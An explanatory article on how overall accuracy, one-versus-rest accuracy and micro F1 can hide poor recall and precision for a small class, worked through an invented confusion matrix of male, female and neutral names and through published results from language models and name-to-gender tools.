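# Per-class and macro-averaged metrics for imbalanced classification, and what overall accuracy hides

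## Three gender labels and the table of predictions

A classifier is a program or rule that sorts items into a fixed set of categories, called classes. The name of a class is its label. A spam filter has two classes, as does a program that guesses from a first name whether a person is a man or a woman. To find out how well a classifier works, people run it on a test set, a collection of items whose true classes they already know, and compare its predictions with those classes. A fair test set shares no items with the training data, the examples the classifier learned from.

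Classes are seldom equal in size. The class share, sometimes called prevalence, is the fraction of items that truly belong to a class. A task is imbalanced when the shares differ greatly, as in detecting fraud among card payments or a rare disease in X-rays, though no fixed ratio defines imbalance. In such a task, a classifier can label nearly all items correctly while getting nearly all of the smallest class wrong, because that class makes up so little of the total. Tasks with three gender labels (male, female and a third) are useful for studying this problem because the third class is usually small and there is confusion over what it contains.

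Researchers set such tasks on names, written text and faces, and the true labels come from a different source for each. For names, they usually come from birth registers. You, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, counted how many girls and boys received each name in records from the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta. For text, the label is the writer's gender. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, gathered 660,000 comments from Reddit and 2.05 million posts from Tumblr. On Tumblr they used the gender or pronouns in bloggers' profiles. On Reddit, commenters had stated their gender for a little over a fifth of the comments, and the researchers labelled the rest by forum, assuming that only men comment in a forum for men. That assumption is generous, and any score on those comments depends on it. For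 faces, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, started from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities and collected 2,000 photographs of 67 people.

### What the third label means

The third label is "neutral", "non-binary" or "unknown", depending on the study. Authors sometimes treat these words as near-synonyms, but "neutral" describes a name, "non-binary" describes a person, and "unknown" means only that the system has not assigned a gender.

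A neutral name is one that parents give to both girls and boys, but researchers have to choose how even the split must be. You and colleagues call a name neutral in a given year if girls and boys each make up at least 10% of the babies who received it. (They label a name female or male from 85% upwards, so a name that goes to girls 88% of the time counts as both female and neutral.) *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in the role of hiring manager, uses a narrower definition. It drops every name whose female and male percentages differ by more than 50 points and keeps the 25 most common of the rest, including Jordan, Jessie, Leslie and Jamie. A name that goes to girls 80% of the time is therefore neutral for You and colleagues but not in the hiring study.

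The gender label for a name can also depend on the country. Gender-guesser is a free program that looks up first names in a list. In the examples that accompany an early version on PyPI (2015), the public index of Python software, it labels Jamie "mostly female" by default and "mostly male" when the user sets the country to Great Britain.

None of this describes the people who have the names. Non-binary is a gender identity that is not exclusively male or female, and a person with any name can have it. The birth records that You and colleagues used list only girls and boys, so every baby with a "neutral" name in their data was registered as one or the other. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of how language technology researchers use personal names, cites a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed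 their name chose a neutral one. So there is some connection between neutral names and gender nonconformity, but the other half chose differently, and many people called Jordan are men or women. Gautam and colleagues want researchers to be clear about whether they are studying names or people. They argue that if researchers are studying people, nobody can know the error rate without asking those people.

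A recent data set from Apple is designed to separate names from pronouns. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) commissioned 640 English texts to test whether language models misgender the people they write about. Of the 120 texts about someone with a neutral name, 30 refer to the person as "he", 30 as "she" and 30 as "they", and 30 use no pronoun. Another 30 texts pair a typically male or female name with "they". Pronouns don't establish a person's gender identity either, but the design at least prevents anyone from inferring it from the name alone.

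The output "unknown" means that the system did not assign a gender, and the reason may have little to do with gender. A later version of the same program, documented in PyPI's *gender-guesser 0.4.0* (2016), returns "andy", for androgynous, when a name is equally likely to be male or female, and "unknown" when the name is missing from its database. This distinction was added in July 2016. The earlier version labeled any name it could not find as androgynous, which would have inflated the number of androgynous names in a list of unfamiliar ones.

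The names a program cannot place are far from random. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, ran gender-guesser on the names of 4.5 million scientists. The program found a gender for around 90% of the Italian, English, German and Nordic names but only about 10% of the Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian ones. This is partly because of the program's list, and partly because the written characters of a Chinese name may give a clear gender cue that is lost when the name is transliterated into the Latin alphabet.

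Users can also create unknowns by requiring a higher confidence score. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three widely used name tools on 11,999 marathon finishers. One, NamSor, returned a gender for every runner and was wrong for 4.8%. When the researchers accepted only answers with a confidence score of at least 90%, the error rate among accepted answers fell to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners were left unclassified.

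Merging the categories can make sense if it suits the research question. Wang and colleagues merged androgynous and unknown names into a "gender-blind" category because they wanted to know what happens to people whose names give a reader no gender cue. In *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), the merged "unknown" category covers 1,326 of 17,772 authorships, or 7.46%. It includes ambiguous names, names that appear in neither of two lookup lists, and authors who are listed only by their initials. According to the study, its categories classify names and do not observe anyone's gender identity. The 7.46% is therefore not the share of neutral names, and it would be a much worse estimate of the share of non-binary researchers.

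The mix-up is easier to make with text. Jaiswal and colleagues audited three existing tools that guess a writer's gender. uClassify returns only male or female, Readable adds "neutral", and HackerFactor adds "unknown" and weak versions of each answer. They then trained their own model with "non-binary" as its third label. They judged Readable the fairest of the existing tools because it returned "neutral" for about 18% of the Reddit comments and 16.5% of the Tumblr posts by non-binary writers. But their published scores for male and female writers imply that Readable also returned "neutral" for roughly 15% of those writers' Reddit comments and 17% of their Tumblr posts. Readable's "neutral" label is therefore almost unrelated to whether the writer is non-binary, and the tool deserves little credit for it.

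### Why the third class is usually small

Some third classes are small because the records contain few cases. In the Alberta register, You and colleagues found fewer than five neutral names per year before 2000, and the numbers rose only after 2010.

Other classes are small or empty because whoever gathered the data had only two categories in mind. Wu and colleagues compared five standard collections of face images and found that all five use only male and female labels, including PPB and FairFace, whose makers set out to balance skin type or race. Sebo and colleagues built their marathon sample from equal numbers of women and men, so it includes no one else, a limitation they acknowledge.

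Researchers also exclude people during analysis. In *Nonbinary Systems* (2020), non-binary planetary scientists complain that most studies of gender in their field assign a binary gender from first names, then remove anyone whose name is ambiguous. These studies therefore either misclassify non-binary scientists or exclude them. In a study of computer science faculty, *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), the name-based tools offered only two genders, so they could not label any non-binary faculty member correctly.

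The size of the third class depends heavily on where the data come from. Jaiswal and colleagues say that data with gender labels are extremely difficult to collect, especially for non-binary people. Yet 1,670 of the 2,588 blogs in their own Tumblr collection belong to the non-binary group, because they selected blogs by the gender information in the profiles. The share of a third class in a data set is therefore a poor guide to how many such people or names exist.

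### A table of 1,000 predictions

The following example is invented, and every later calculation uses it. A test set holds 1,000 first names: 480 male, 480 female and 40 neutral. The class shares are 48%, 48% and 4%. "Neutral" has the sense that applies to names, a name given to both girls and boys, and implies nothing about the identity of anyone who bears it. A classifier that can return all three labels produces these results:

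| True class | Predicted male | Predicted female | Predicted neutral | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 450 | 28 | 2 | 480 |
| Female | 25 | 453 | 2 | 480 |
| Neutral | 20 | 14 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 495 | 495 | 10 | 1,000 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. It holds counts, with the true classes in rows and the predicted classes in columns. Some authors swap the two, so it helps to check the headings first.

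Each row of the table covers the names in one true class and shows how the classifier labelled them. Of the 40 neutral names, it labelled 20 male, 14 female and 6 neutral. Each column covers the names that received one label and shows their true classes. The classifier labelled 495 names male, of which 450 are male, 25 are female and 20 are neutral. The row totals depend only on the test set, but the column totals also depend on the classifier, which used the neutral label just 10 times although 40 names are neutral.

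The correct predictions lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 450, 453 and 6. In total, the classifier labels 909 of the 1,000 names correctly, but only 6 of the 40 neutral ones. Each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of mistake, such as the 28 male names labeled female.

Some published tables have more columns than rows. The table in the marathon study by Sebo and colleagues has two rows, for women and men, and a third column for names left unclassified. When it was not given the runners' nationality, the tool Gender API labelled 5,262 of the 6,000 women as women and 723 as men, and left 15 unclassified. No runner's true class is "unclassified", so no entry in that column can be correct. The neutral column in the invented table can contain correct entries, because "neutral" is the right answer for 40 of the names.

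Recall and precision measure how well a classifier does on a single class. Recall is the fraction of items in the class that the classifier labels correctly, and some papers call it the accuracy for that class. Precision is the fraction of items given the class's label that belong to the class.

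## How overall accuracy is made up, and what it hides

Overall accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. In the invented table it is 909 out of 1,000, or 90.9%. Each class supplies part of the 909, and that part equals the size of the class times its recall: 480 male names times 0.9375 gives the 450 that the classifier got right. Dividing everything by 1,000 turns the class sizes into class shares, so

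overall accuracy = the sum over all classes of (class share × recall)

For the invented table, this gives

0.48 × 0.9375 + 0.48 × 0.944 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.450 + 0.453 + 0.006 = 0.909

For any classifier on any test set, accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set, regardless of how much each class matters. Male names contribute 45.0 of the 90.9 points of accuracy, and neutral names contribute 0.6. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that this weighting ties the score to the class shares of one data set.

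When the recall for one class changes, accuracy changes by that amount times that class's share of the examples. If the classifier recognised every neutral name, it would get 34 more names right, and accuracy would rise by 3.4 points, to 94.3%. Raising the male and female recalls by about 3.5 points each, from roughly 94% to 97.5%, would increase accuracy by the same amount. Anyone who tunes the classifier for accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the first improvement, although it would fix a class that the classifier now gets almost entirely wrong.

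A classifier that never predicts "neutral" can still score 96% if it labels all the other names correctly. If the classifier in the table stopped using the neutral label, it would lose its 6 correct neutral predictions and might gain up to 4 from the male and female names it had wrongly labeled neutral, so its accuracy would be between 90.3% and 90.7%. That drop is smaller than the variation in accuracy between random samples of 1,000 names, which is typically about 0.9 points.

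Accuracy and the class shares set a lower bound on recall for the neutral class. In the worst case, all the errors fall on neutral names, so recall is at least 1 − (error rate / class share). With an error rate of 9.1% and a share of 4%, this bound is below zero, so the classifier could have found every neutral name or none. Accuracy must exceed 96% to guarantee that the classifier found any neutral names, and reach 98% to guarantee that it found at least half of them.

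The classifier made 91 errors: 30 on male names, 27 on female names and 34 on neutral names. The neutral class makes up 4% of the names but accounts for 37% of the errors.

Opitz calls accuracy an important statistic because it estimates the probability that a prediction on the data is correct. If someone runs the classifier on a million names with the same class shares, and all mistakes are equally serious, 90.9% is the figure they need. It becomes misleading when the class shares are different in use, or when a reader takes it as a measure of how well the classifier does on each class.

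A common safeguard is to compare the score with a constant answer, a rule that gives every item the label of the largest class. The accuracy of that rule equals the largest class's share of the test set. In the invented table, the male and female classes tie for largest at 48% each, and the classifier beats the rule by almost 43 points, so the comparison does not reveal the problem with the neutral names. It is much more useful when one class dominates the test set, as in some of the data below.

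### Five language models on names from three countries

The study of birth records by You and colleagues reports recalls that can be used in the formula. It labels each name separately for each year, so the same name can appear several times with different labels. For example, Victory is labeled male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016.

For their main test sets, You and colleagues drew equal numbers of male, female and neutral names from each year. They took 300 names per label per year from the American records for 1914 to 2022, 273 from Alberta for 2013 to 2020 and 32 from France for 1908 to 2022. They used most of these names for training, which left 9,810 American, 672 Canadian and 1,380 French items for testing. A rare name counts as much as a common one in such a sample. According to the US Social Security Administration, the thousand most popular names covered about 72% of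 American births in 2025. The full list is far longer, so a random draw from it contains many names that few people have. The scores therefore measure how well a model classifies names, and could be quite different if each name were weighted by the number of people who have it.

The researchers gave the names to five general-purpose language models, without examples, and asked for "male", "female" or "neutral". They also trained three smaller language models, including BERT, on the labelled names. These are the results on the American names when the model saw only the first name, in percent:

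| Model | Male recall | Female recall | Neutral recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 67.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 36.0 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 88.1 |

Each class makes up one third of the examples, so the accuracy in the last column is the unweighted mean of the three recalls. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 68.1% is barely above 66.7%, the highest possible score for a model that never answers "neutral". This failure is visible in the accuracy because the neutral class is large. With the class shares of the invented table, the same three recalls would give an accuracy of 91.0%.

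Accuracy can hide differences between classes even when the classes are the same size. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy, yet Mixtral recognises more than half of the neutral names and Llama 3 about one in eight. Mixtral also has a much lower recall on male names, and the two differences cancel out in the average.

Part of the models' trouble with neutral names probably comes from the labels. The prompt defined a neutral name as one "not predominantly associated with any single gender", but did not mention that You and colleagues counted a name as neutral if each gender made up at least 10% of the people with that name. A model that answers "female" for a name given to girls four times out of five has followed the prompt sensibly but is marked wrong. The trained models had an advantage because they could learn the threshold from examples. They may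 also have seen some of the test names during training, under a different year. BERT's 90.6% therefore does not prove that the general-purpose models lacked knowledge of the names. The paper does not break down the neutral names by how evenly they split between genders, which would show how much the threshold matters.

In a second round, the prompt included the year of birth. This lowered GPT-3.5's recall on neutral names from 16.0% to 14.4%, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 68.1% to 68.5%, because it did better on male names. Claude 3 Haiku's recall on neutral names fell from 30.0% to 7.0%, while its accuracy fell by only 6 points. You et al. conclude that the birth year does not improve accuracy overall. That is fair for most of the models, but for Claude 3 Haiku the more important result is that it almost stopped recognising neutral names.

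### A test set where most names are neutral

You and colleagues also tested the models on names whose label had changed over the years. They took the American and French names from their test sets. The Canadian test set had only 63 such names, so for Canada they used the training data. This produced 1,308 items, of which 1,084 are neutral, 110 male and 114 female.

Neutral names are rare in Alberta's records, but they make up 82.9% of the items here. Sampling probably explains much of this. Drawing 273 names a year from each label takes in many of the available neutral names but only a small fraction of the male ones, so a name that switches between the two labels is more likely to enter the data in its neutral years.

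The published recalls, given only the first name and no examples, correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| True class | Items | Llama 2 correct | GPT-3.5 correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 1,084 | 1,069 (98.6%) | 532 (49.1%) |
| Male | 110 | 24 (21.8%) | 95 (86.4%) |
| Female | 114 | 32 (28.1%) | 89 (78.1%) |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,125 (86.0%) | 716 (54.7%) |

Llama 2's accuracy is more than 31 points higher than GPT-3.5's. But a program that always answers "neutral" would score 82.9%. Llama 2 correctly classifies 56 male and female names but misclassifies 15 neutral ones, so it gets only 41 more names right than that program. GPT-3.5 scores far below the program, even though it correctly classifies most of the names in two of the three classes. GPT-3.5 does better than Llama 2 on the mean of the three recalls, which gives each class equal weight, scoring 71.2% against 49.5%.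 Always answering "neutral" would score 33.3% on that measure.

Neither model is good at this task. Llama 2 hardly distinguishes between names, and GPT-3.5 misclassifies half of the neutral ones. Some errors are unavoidable when the input is only a name. If a name occurs once as neutral and once as male, a model that predicts the same label both times must be wrong at least once.

You and colleagues attribute Llama 3's low accuracy on these names, 33.1%, to the imbalance. They also call Llama 2's predictions biased because it labels most names neutral, and they suggest, without testing this, that its training with human feedback rewarded inclusive answers. Llama 2 still has the highest accuracy in their table by a wide margin, so a reader who skips the class counts in the appendix could easily pick it as the best model for neutral names.

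When the majority class is this large, small changes in its recall move overall accuracy. On the French names with changing labels, 75.5% of which are neutral, the researchers tried a second wording of the prompt that gave GPT-3.5 the role of a gender prediction tool. Its recall for male and female names stayed the same, but its neutral recall fell from 16.5% to 9.7%. Multiplying that 6.8-point drop by the neutral share gives a 5.1-point loss in accuracy. In the invented table, the same drop in recall would lower accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

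The formula is also a quick way to check a published table. The appendix lists 59 male and 51 female names in the French set. With those counts, GPT-3.5's three recalls give an accuracy of about 33.9%, but the paper reports 34.3%. Swapping the counts makes the figures agree, and the reported male recall of 78.43% then matches exactly 40 names out of 51. The appendix almost certainly has the two counts reversed. The mistake is minor, but no one could have found it from the accuracy alone.

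### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well newer systems can handle neutral names. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models with the same three labels. Tests from 2025 and 2026 either leave out the neutral label or give the third answer a different meaning.

*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025), a study of stereotypes in language models, checked whether four models could tell men's names from women's. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all of them right, and the other three scored 98% or more for both classes. The prompts offered only "man" and "woman", and the researchers had chosen lists of clearly gendered names, so the high scores are no evidence of how the models would label neutral names such as Jordan or Leslie. Kotek and colleagues include neutral names, but they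 look at the pronouns a model introduces when it rewrites a text and do not ask it to label the name.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked three language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign a gender to 10,000 Chinese first names written in Latin letters. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names and Gemini for 71.6%. When they chose a gender, Haiku gave the more common one for that name 85.1% of the time and Gemini 87.7%. If every name without a label counts as an error, these scores fall to 7.0% for Haiku and 24.9% for Gemini.

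Neither pair of figures shows how well the models recognise neutral names. The researchers deliberately drew half of their sample from names whose bearers are between 20% and 80% women, all of which You et al. would call neutral. "Unknown" is a reasonable reply to many of these names, but the researchers score each name against its majority gender, so "unknown" always counts as wrong. This scoring suits their purpose, which is to find out what happens when social scientists use such labels to estimate group differences. However, a model that replies "unknown" because a name is ambiguous can get the same total score as one that lacks information about the name.

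*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify a named person's gender identity from the pronouns in a short text. "She" should lead to "female", and newer pronouns such as "xe" to "non-binary", whatever the name suggests. As in the Canadian data, the third class, here "non-binary", is the largest. It holds 16,200 of the 19,800 items, so a model that always answered "non-binary" would score 81.8%.

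The study's averages give each class equal weight, and by that measure DeepSeek-V3 beats Claude 4 Sonnet, 95.1% to 91.4%. Weighting each class's recall by its size gives overall accuracies of about 91.2% for DeepSeek and 96.7% for Claude, which reverses the order. Claude's main weakness was people with a female name and male pronouns. It labelled only 41.7% of them male, which lowered its recall for the male class to 80.0%, but that class holds just 9% of the items. DeepSeek did worst on people with a male name and newer pronouns, who belong to the much larger non-binary class. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on whether classes or items are weighted equally. GPT-4o is the best of the five models either way, with recall above 98% for each class.

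Class sizes matter just as much for older tools. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) tested genderComputer, a program that looks up names in national statistics to infer gender. They selected 440 user names from the programming site Stack Overflow, of which the program had labelled 80% male and 10% female and had been unable to assign 10%. Paid workers then judged each name as "Male", "Female" or "Neither". The program agreed with the workers on 84% of the names, which the researchers describe as strong overall performance.

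The rate of agreement was 90% for the names that the program had labelled male, 59% for the female ones and 61% for those it had left unassigned. The sum 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.61 gives the 84%. Because the researchers chose the names by the program's own answers, this sum runs along the columns of the confusion matrix. It multiplies the share of each label among the predictions by the precision for that label, and always gives the same accuracy as the version with class shares and recalls. (The study's table lists these three rates as recall, but the 59% is 26 of the 44 names that the program had labelled female.)

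The workers were also sometimes wrong. The researchers reviewed the 18 disputed "female" names and agreed with the program on 9 of them. Correcting these removed half of the disagreements about female names but raised overall accuracy by only two points, to 86%. In the same study, the language model Mistral-7B agreed with the workers on 80% of the names but found only a third of the female ones.

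### One class against the rest

In a paper, "the accuracy for neutral names" usually means the recall. Sometimes it means one-versus-rest accuracy, which is the share of all names correctly classified as neutral or not neutral, so a correct "not neutral" counts as much as a correct "neutral".

In the invented table, the classifier correctly labels 6 of the 40 neutral names as neutral and 956 of the 960 others as not neutral. Its accuracy for the neutral class is therefore 962 out of 1,000, or 96.2%, even though it missed 34 of the 40 neutral names. Labeling every name "not neutral" would score 96.0%.

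The same calculation gives 92.5% for the male class and 93.1% for the female class. The neutral class has by far the lowest recall but the highest one-versus-rest accuracy, because nearly all the names are easy cases of "not neutral". The smaller a class is, the more its one-versus-rest accuracy depends on items that don't belong to it.

Averaging the three figures makes things worse. The mean is 93.9%, three points above the overall accuracy, although the predictions are the same. Each mistake counts against two classes and leaves the third untouched. If the classifier labels a male name female, it has answered "is it male?" and "is it female?" wrongly, but it still gets credit for saying that the name is not neutral. The 91 mistakes therefore become 182 wrong answers to 3,000 questions:

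average one-versus-rest accuracy = 1 − 2 × error rate / number of classes = 1 − 2 × 0.091 / 3 = 0.939

With three classes, a classifier that gets every single item wrong would still average 33.3%. With ten classes it would average 80%.

The name "micro F1" can also mislead. The score is calculated from the total correct answers, misses and false alarms across all classes. Opitz proves that in a task of this kind, micro F1, micro precision and micro recall all equal overall accuracy, so reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

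When a paper's wording is unclear, readers can often work out from its numbers which measure it used. You et al. report "an accuracy score for each gender". On the balanced American names, GPT-3.5's three scores average 68.1%, the same as its overall accuracy. This indicates that the scores are recalls, because recalls always average to overall accuracy when the classes are equal in size, while one-versus-rest accuracies for the same predictions would average 78.7%.

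## Precision and recall for each class

Recall and precision both start from the number of correct predictions for a class. Recall divides it by the class's row total in the confusion matrix, and precision divides it by the column total:

recall = correct predictions for the class / items truly in the class

precision = correct predictions for the class / items given the class's label

F1 combines the two scores in their harmonic mean, which also has a simpler form in counts:

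F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (items truly in the class + items given the label)

The invented table gives these scores:

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 450/480 = 93.8% | 450/495 = 90.9% | 900/975 = 92.3% |
| Female | 453/480 = 94.4% | 453/495 = 91.5% | 906/975 = 92.9% |
| Neutral | 6/40 = 15.0% | 6/10 = 60.0% | 12/50 = 24.0% |

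The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. For neutral names the plain mean would be 37.5%, well above the F1 of 24.0%. As Opitz points out, F1 does not depend on how the errors for a class divide into misses and false alarms. A classifier that found 24 of the 40 neutral names but used the neutral label 160 times would have a recall of 60%, a precision of 15% and the same F1 of 24.0%. It would also label 136 male and female names neutral, compared with only four for the classifier in the table.

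### Who needs which score

Recall matters most to the people being classified, because they want to be labeled correctly. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best gender tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women. High precision for the "female" label doesn't help those women, because it only means that the tool is usually right when it assigns that label.

Precision matters most to an analyst who needs to trust the labels. Someone who studies neutral names by collecting the 10 labelled neutral will include 4 that aren't neutral. Such errors pull a group's average towards the averages of other groups, so differences between groups usually look smaller than they are. Pipal and colleagues measured this effect in a sample of North Carolina voters who had stated their race, where 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats. When they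 used labels from race-guessing tools instead, the gap looked 36% to 65% too small, depending on the tool.

An analyst who only wants to count a class needs both scores, because

number of labels = true number × recall / precision

For neutral names this gives 40 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 10. The predicted count matches the true count whenever recall equals precision, even if both are very low.

A classifier can often gain precision by giving up recall. The test of Chinese names by Pipal and colleagues shows how far this can go. They compared language models with Genderize.io, a commercial service that looks up how often women and men have a name. For names with mostly female bearers, they found these scores, from which the F1 follows:

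| Tool | Recall, female | Precision, female | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 91.7% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 87.9% | 55.7% |
| Genderize.io | 61.6% | 69.2% | 65.2% |

Haiku would be the best choice for compiling a short list of female names with few mistakes, and the worst for finding as many female names as possible. Genderize.io ranks highest on F1 because F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit either purpose.

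Haiku's recall is low mainly because it answered "Unknown" for most names. An "Unknown" answer for a female name counts as a miss, which lowers recall, but it doesn't affect precision because it adds nothing to the "female" column. Some authors also exclude unanswered items from recall, which can change the result greatly. In the voter study, Haiku labelled only a quarter of the Black voters and 67.2% of those labels were correct, so it correctly labelled 16.8% of all Black voters. Pipal and colleagues report that Haiku's F1 for this class is 0.79 among the voters it labelled and 0.29 when the unlabelled voters count as missed.

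Research on name tools often uses overall error rates instead. *How accurate are gender detection tools*, a study of 20,000 Chinese given names, reports its counts in a table with an extra column for unknown answers, as the marathon study does. Its first measure is the total number of wrong and missing answers for both genders, divided by the number of names. Readers can calculate the recall and precision for women from the table, but not from that rate.

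### Where the missed names went

The off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix show what the 15% recall doesn't: the classifier labelled 20 of the 34 missed neutral names male and 14 female. Neutral names are only 4% of the total but account for 20 of the 45 false "male" labels, or 44%.

With three classes, a reader who has the class sizes and all six precision and recall scores can get close to these numbers. The class sizes and recalls give the diagonal, and the precisions then give the column totals. One quantity remains free, but in the invented table the six scores limit the number of neutral names labelled male to between 18 and 22. Without the precisions, it could be anywhere from 0 to 34. With ten classes, 71 quantities remain free, so the reader needs the full matrix.

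Errors distort a comparison between groups more when they all go the same way than when they scatter. One tool in the voter study, WRU, infers race from census data on surnames. Without address information, it labelled 16.7% of the Black voters correctly and 82.0% as White. Nearly all of the Black voters it mislabelled were therefore placed in the group that an analyst would compare them with. Since most Black voters in the sample are Democrats, the group labelled White looks more Democratic than White voters actually are.

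### A label that is never used

If the classifier had never predicted "neutral", its recall for that class would be 0/40, or zero. Its precision would be 0/0, which is undefined, because there would be no neutral predictions to check.

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the function *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support* sets an undefined precision to 0 by default and raises a warning, according to its documentation. Users can choose a different value, and since version 1.3 they can have the function return "not a number".

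The default precision of 0 is easy to misread, since a classifier that used the label 50 times and was wrong every time would also get 0. Setting the value to 1 is worse, because it gives a classifier perfect precision for a class it never finds. "Not a number" best shows that precision is undefined, although some programs then drop the class from later calculations. F1 is still defined here, because the formula in counts gives 0/40, which is 0. scikit-learn treats F1 as undefined only when the test set has no items of the class and the classifier never predicts it.

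The results You and colleagues report don't show whether Llama 3's precision for neutral names was zero or undefined in one test. On French names whose label had changed over time, with the birth year in the prompt, the model labelled none of the 339 neutral names correctly and got 6 of the 110 male and female names wrong. If it labelled any of those 6 neutral, its precision for the class is zero. Otherwise, it never used the neutral label, and precision is undefined.

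Recall is undefined when the test set has no items of the class, as for non-binary people in the five face collections that Wu and colleagues compared. Researchers may also have good reason to leave out a label that does appear in the test set. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* excludes names labelled "unknown" from its calculations because they do not form a gender class. The people who labelled the names by hand used "unknown" when they could not find enough information about a person online, so recall for that label would have measured how often the tools also failed on names that the labellers could not classify.

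### How precision depends on class shares

Recall uses a single row of the confusion matrix, so adding more neutral names of the same kind does not change the fraction that the classifier recognises. Precision uses a column, which mixes items from every class, so it changes when the class sizes change.

The size of the effect follows from the false alarm rate, the fraction of all other items that wrongly get the label. The classifier labelled 4 of the 960 male and female names neutral, a false alarm rate of 0.42%. Precision is then

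precision = share × recall / (share × recall + (1 − share) × false alarm rate)

With a neutral share of 4%, this gives 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.004) = 60%. It is quicker to work with the ratio of right to wrong labels:

right / wrong = share / (1 − share) × recall / false alarm rate

The last factor is 0.15 / 0.00417 = 36. It describes the classifier and does not depend on the class shares. When 4% of names are neutral, the first factor is 4/96, and there are 1.5 right labels for every wrong one. If the classes were equal in size, the first factor would be 1/2, which would give 18 right labels for every wrong one and a precision of 94.7%. If only 1% of names were neutral, precision would fall to 26.7%.

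The effect on the other two classes is easiest to see in counts. Multiplying the neutral row by 12 gives all three classes 480 names without changing any error rate:

| True class | Predicted male | Predicted female | Predicted neutral | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 450 | 28 | 2 | 480 |
| Female | 25 | 453 | 2 | 480 |
| Neutral | 240 | 168 | 72 | 480 |
| Precision | 62.9% | 69.8% | 94.7% | |

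Neutral precision is now the highest of the three, although the classifier still misses 85% of neutral names. Male precision has dropped from 90.9% to 62.9% because the classifier now labels 240 neutral names as male, up from 20. The F1 for neutral names rises only from 24.0% to 25.9% because their recall is still low.

Opitz uses the same kind of scaling to test whether a metric depends on class shares. This assumes that a class changes in size but not in content, which may not hold in real data. In the Canadian records, GPT-3.5 recognised 27.7% of the neutral names in the balanced test set of You and colleagues, but 49.1% of the neutral names among those with changing labels. The second set contains different neutral names, which were evidently easier for this model. The class share cannot explain the difference, because the model labelled each name separately.

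Precision figures from a test set therefore need adjusting before anyone applies them to data with a different class balance. In the sample of Chinese names, half of the names are mostly female. On a list where one in five is mostly female, if recall and false alarm rates stayed the same, the precision of Haiku's "female" label would fall from 91.7% to about 73%, and that of Genderize.io's from 69.2% to about 36%.

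### Estimating precision from published recalls

You and colleagues report recalls but neither precisions nor a confusion matrix. Their class sizes still make it possible to work out a minimum for neutral precision. The balanced American test set has 3,270 names per class. Llama 2 correctly labelled 3,259 neutral names, 63 male names and 210 female names, so it got 6,267 male and female names wrong. In the worst case it labelled all of those neutral, and its precision is

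3,259 / (3,259 + 6,267) = 34.2%

The recalls give only a minimum for neutral precision because they show how many male and female names were misclassified, but not which labels the model gave them. If Llama 2 had mislabelled male names only as female and female names only as male, it would have made no false neutral predictions, and its neutral precision would be 100%. The true figure is probably close to the minimum, because the researchers write that Llama 2 labelled nearly all names neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have a neutral precision of 33.3%.

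The same calculation for the other models, using only the first name, gives the following:

| Model | Neutral recall | Minimum neutral precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 99.7% | 34.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 | 13.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 90.6% | 77.5% |

You et al. write that Llama 2 did best at identifying neutral names. It has the highest recall for that class, but unless its precision is far above the lowest possible value, each of the other models is right more often when it answers "neutral".

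On the Canadian names with changing labels, Llama 2's neutral recall is nearly the same, 98.6%, but its minimum precision is much higher. It labelled 1,069 neutral names correctly and 168 male and female names incorrectly, so its precision is at least 1,069 / 1,237 = 86.4%. The minimum is higher mostly because 82.9% of these names are neutral. With equal classes and the same error rates, it would be 39.6%. The model is only slightly better at telling names apart here than on the American names.

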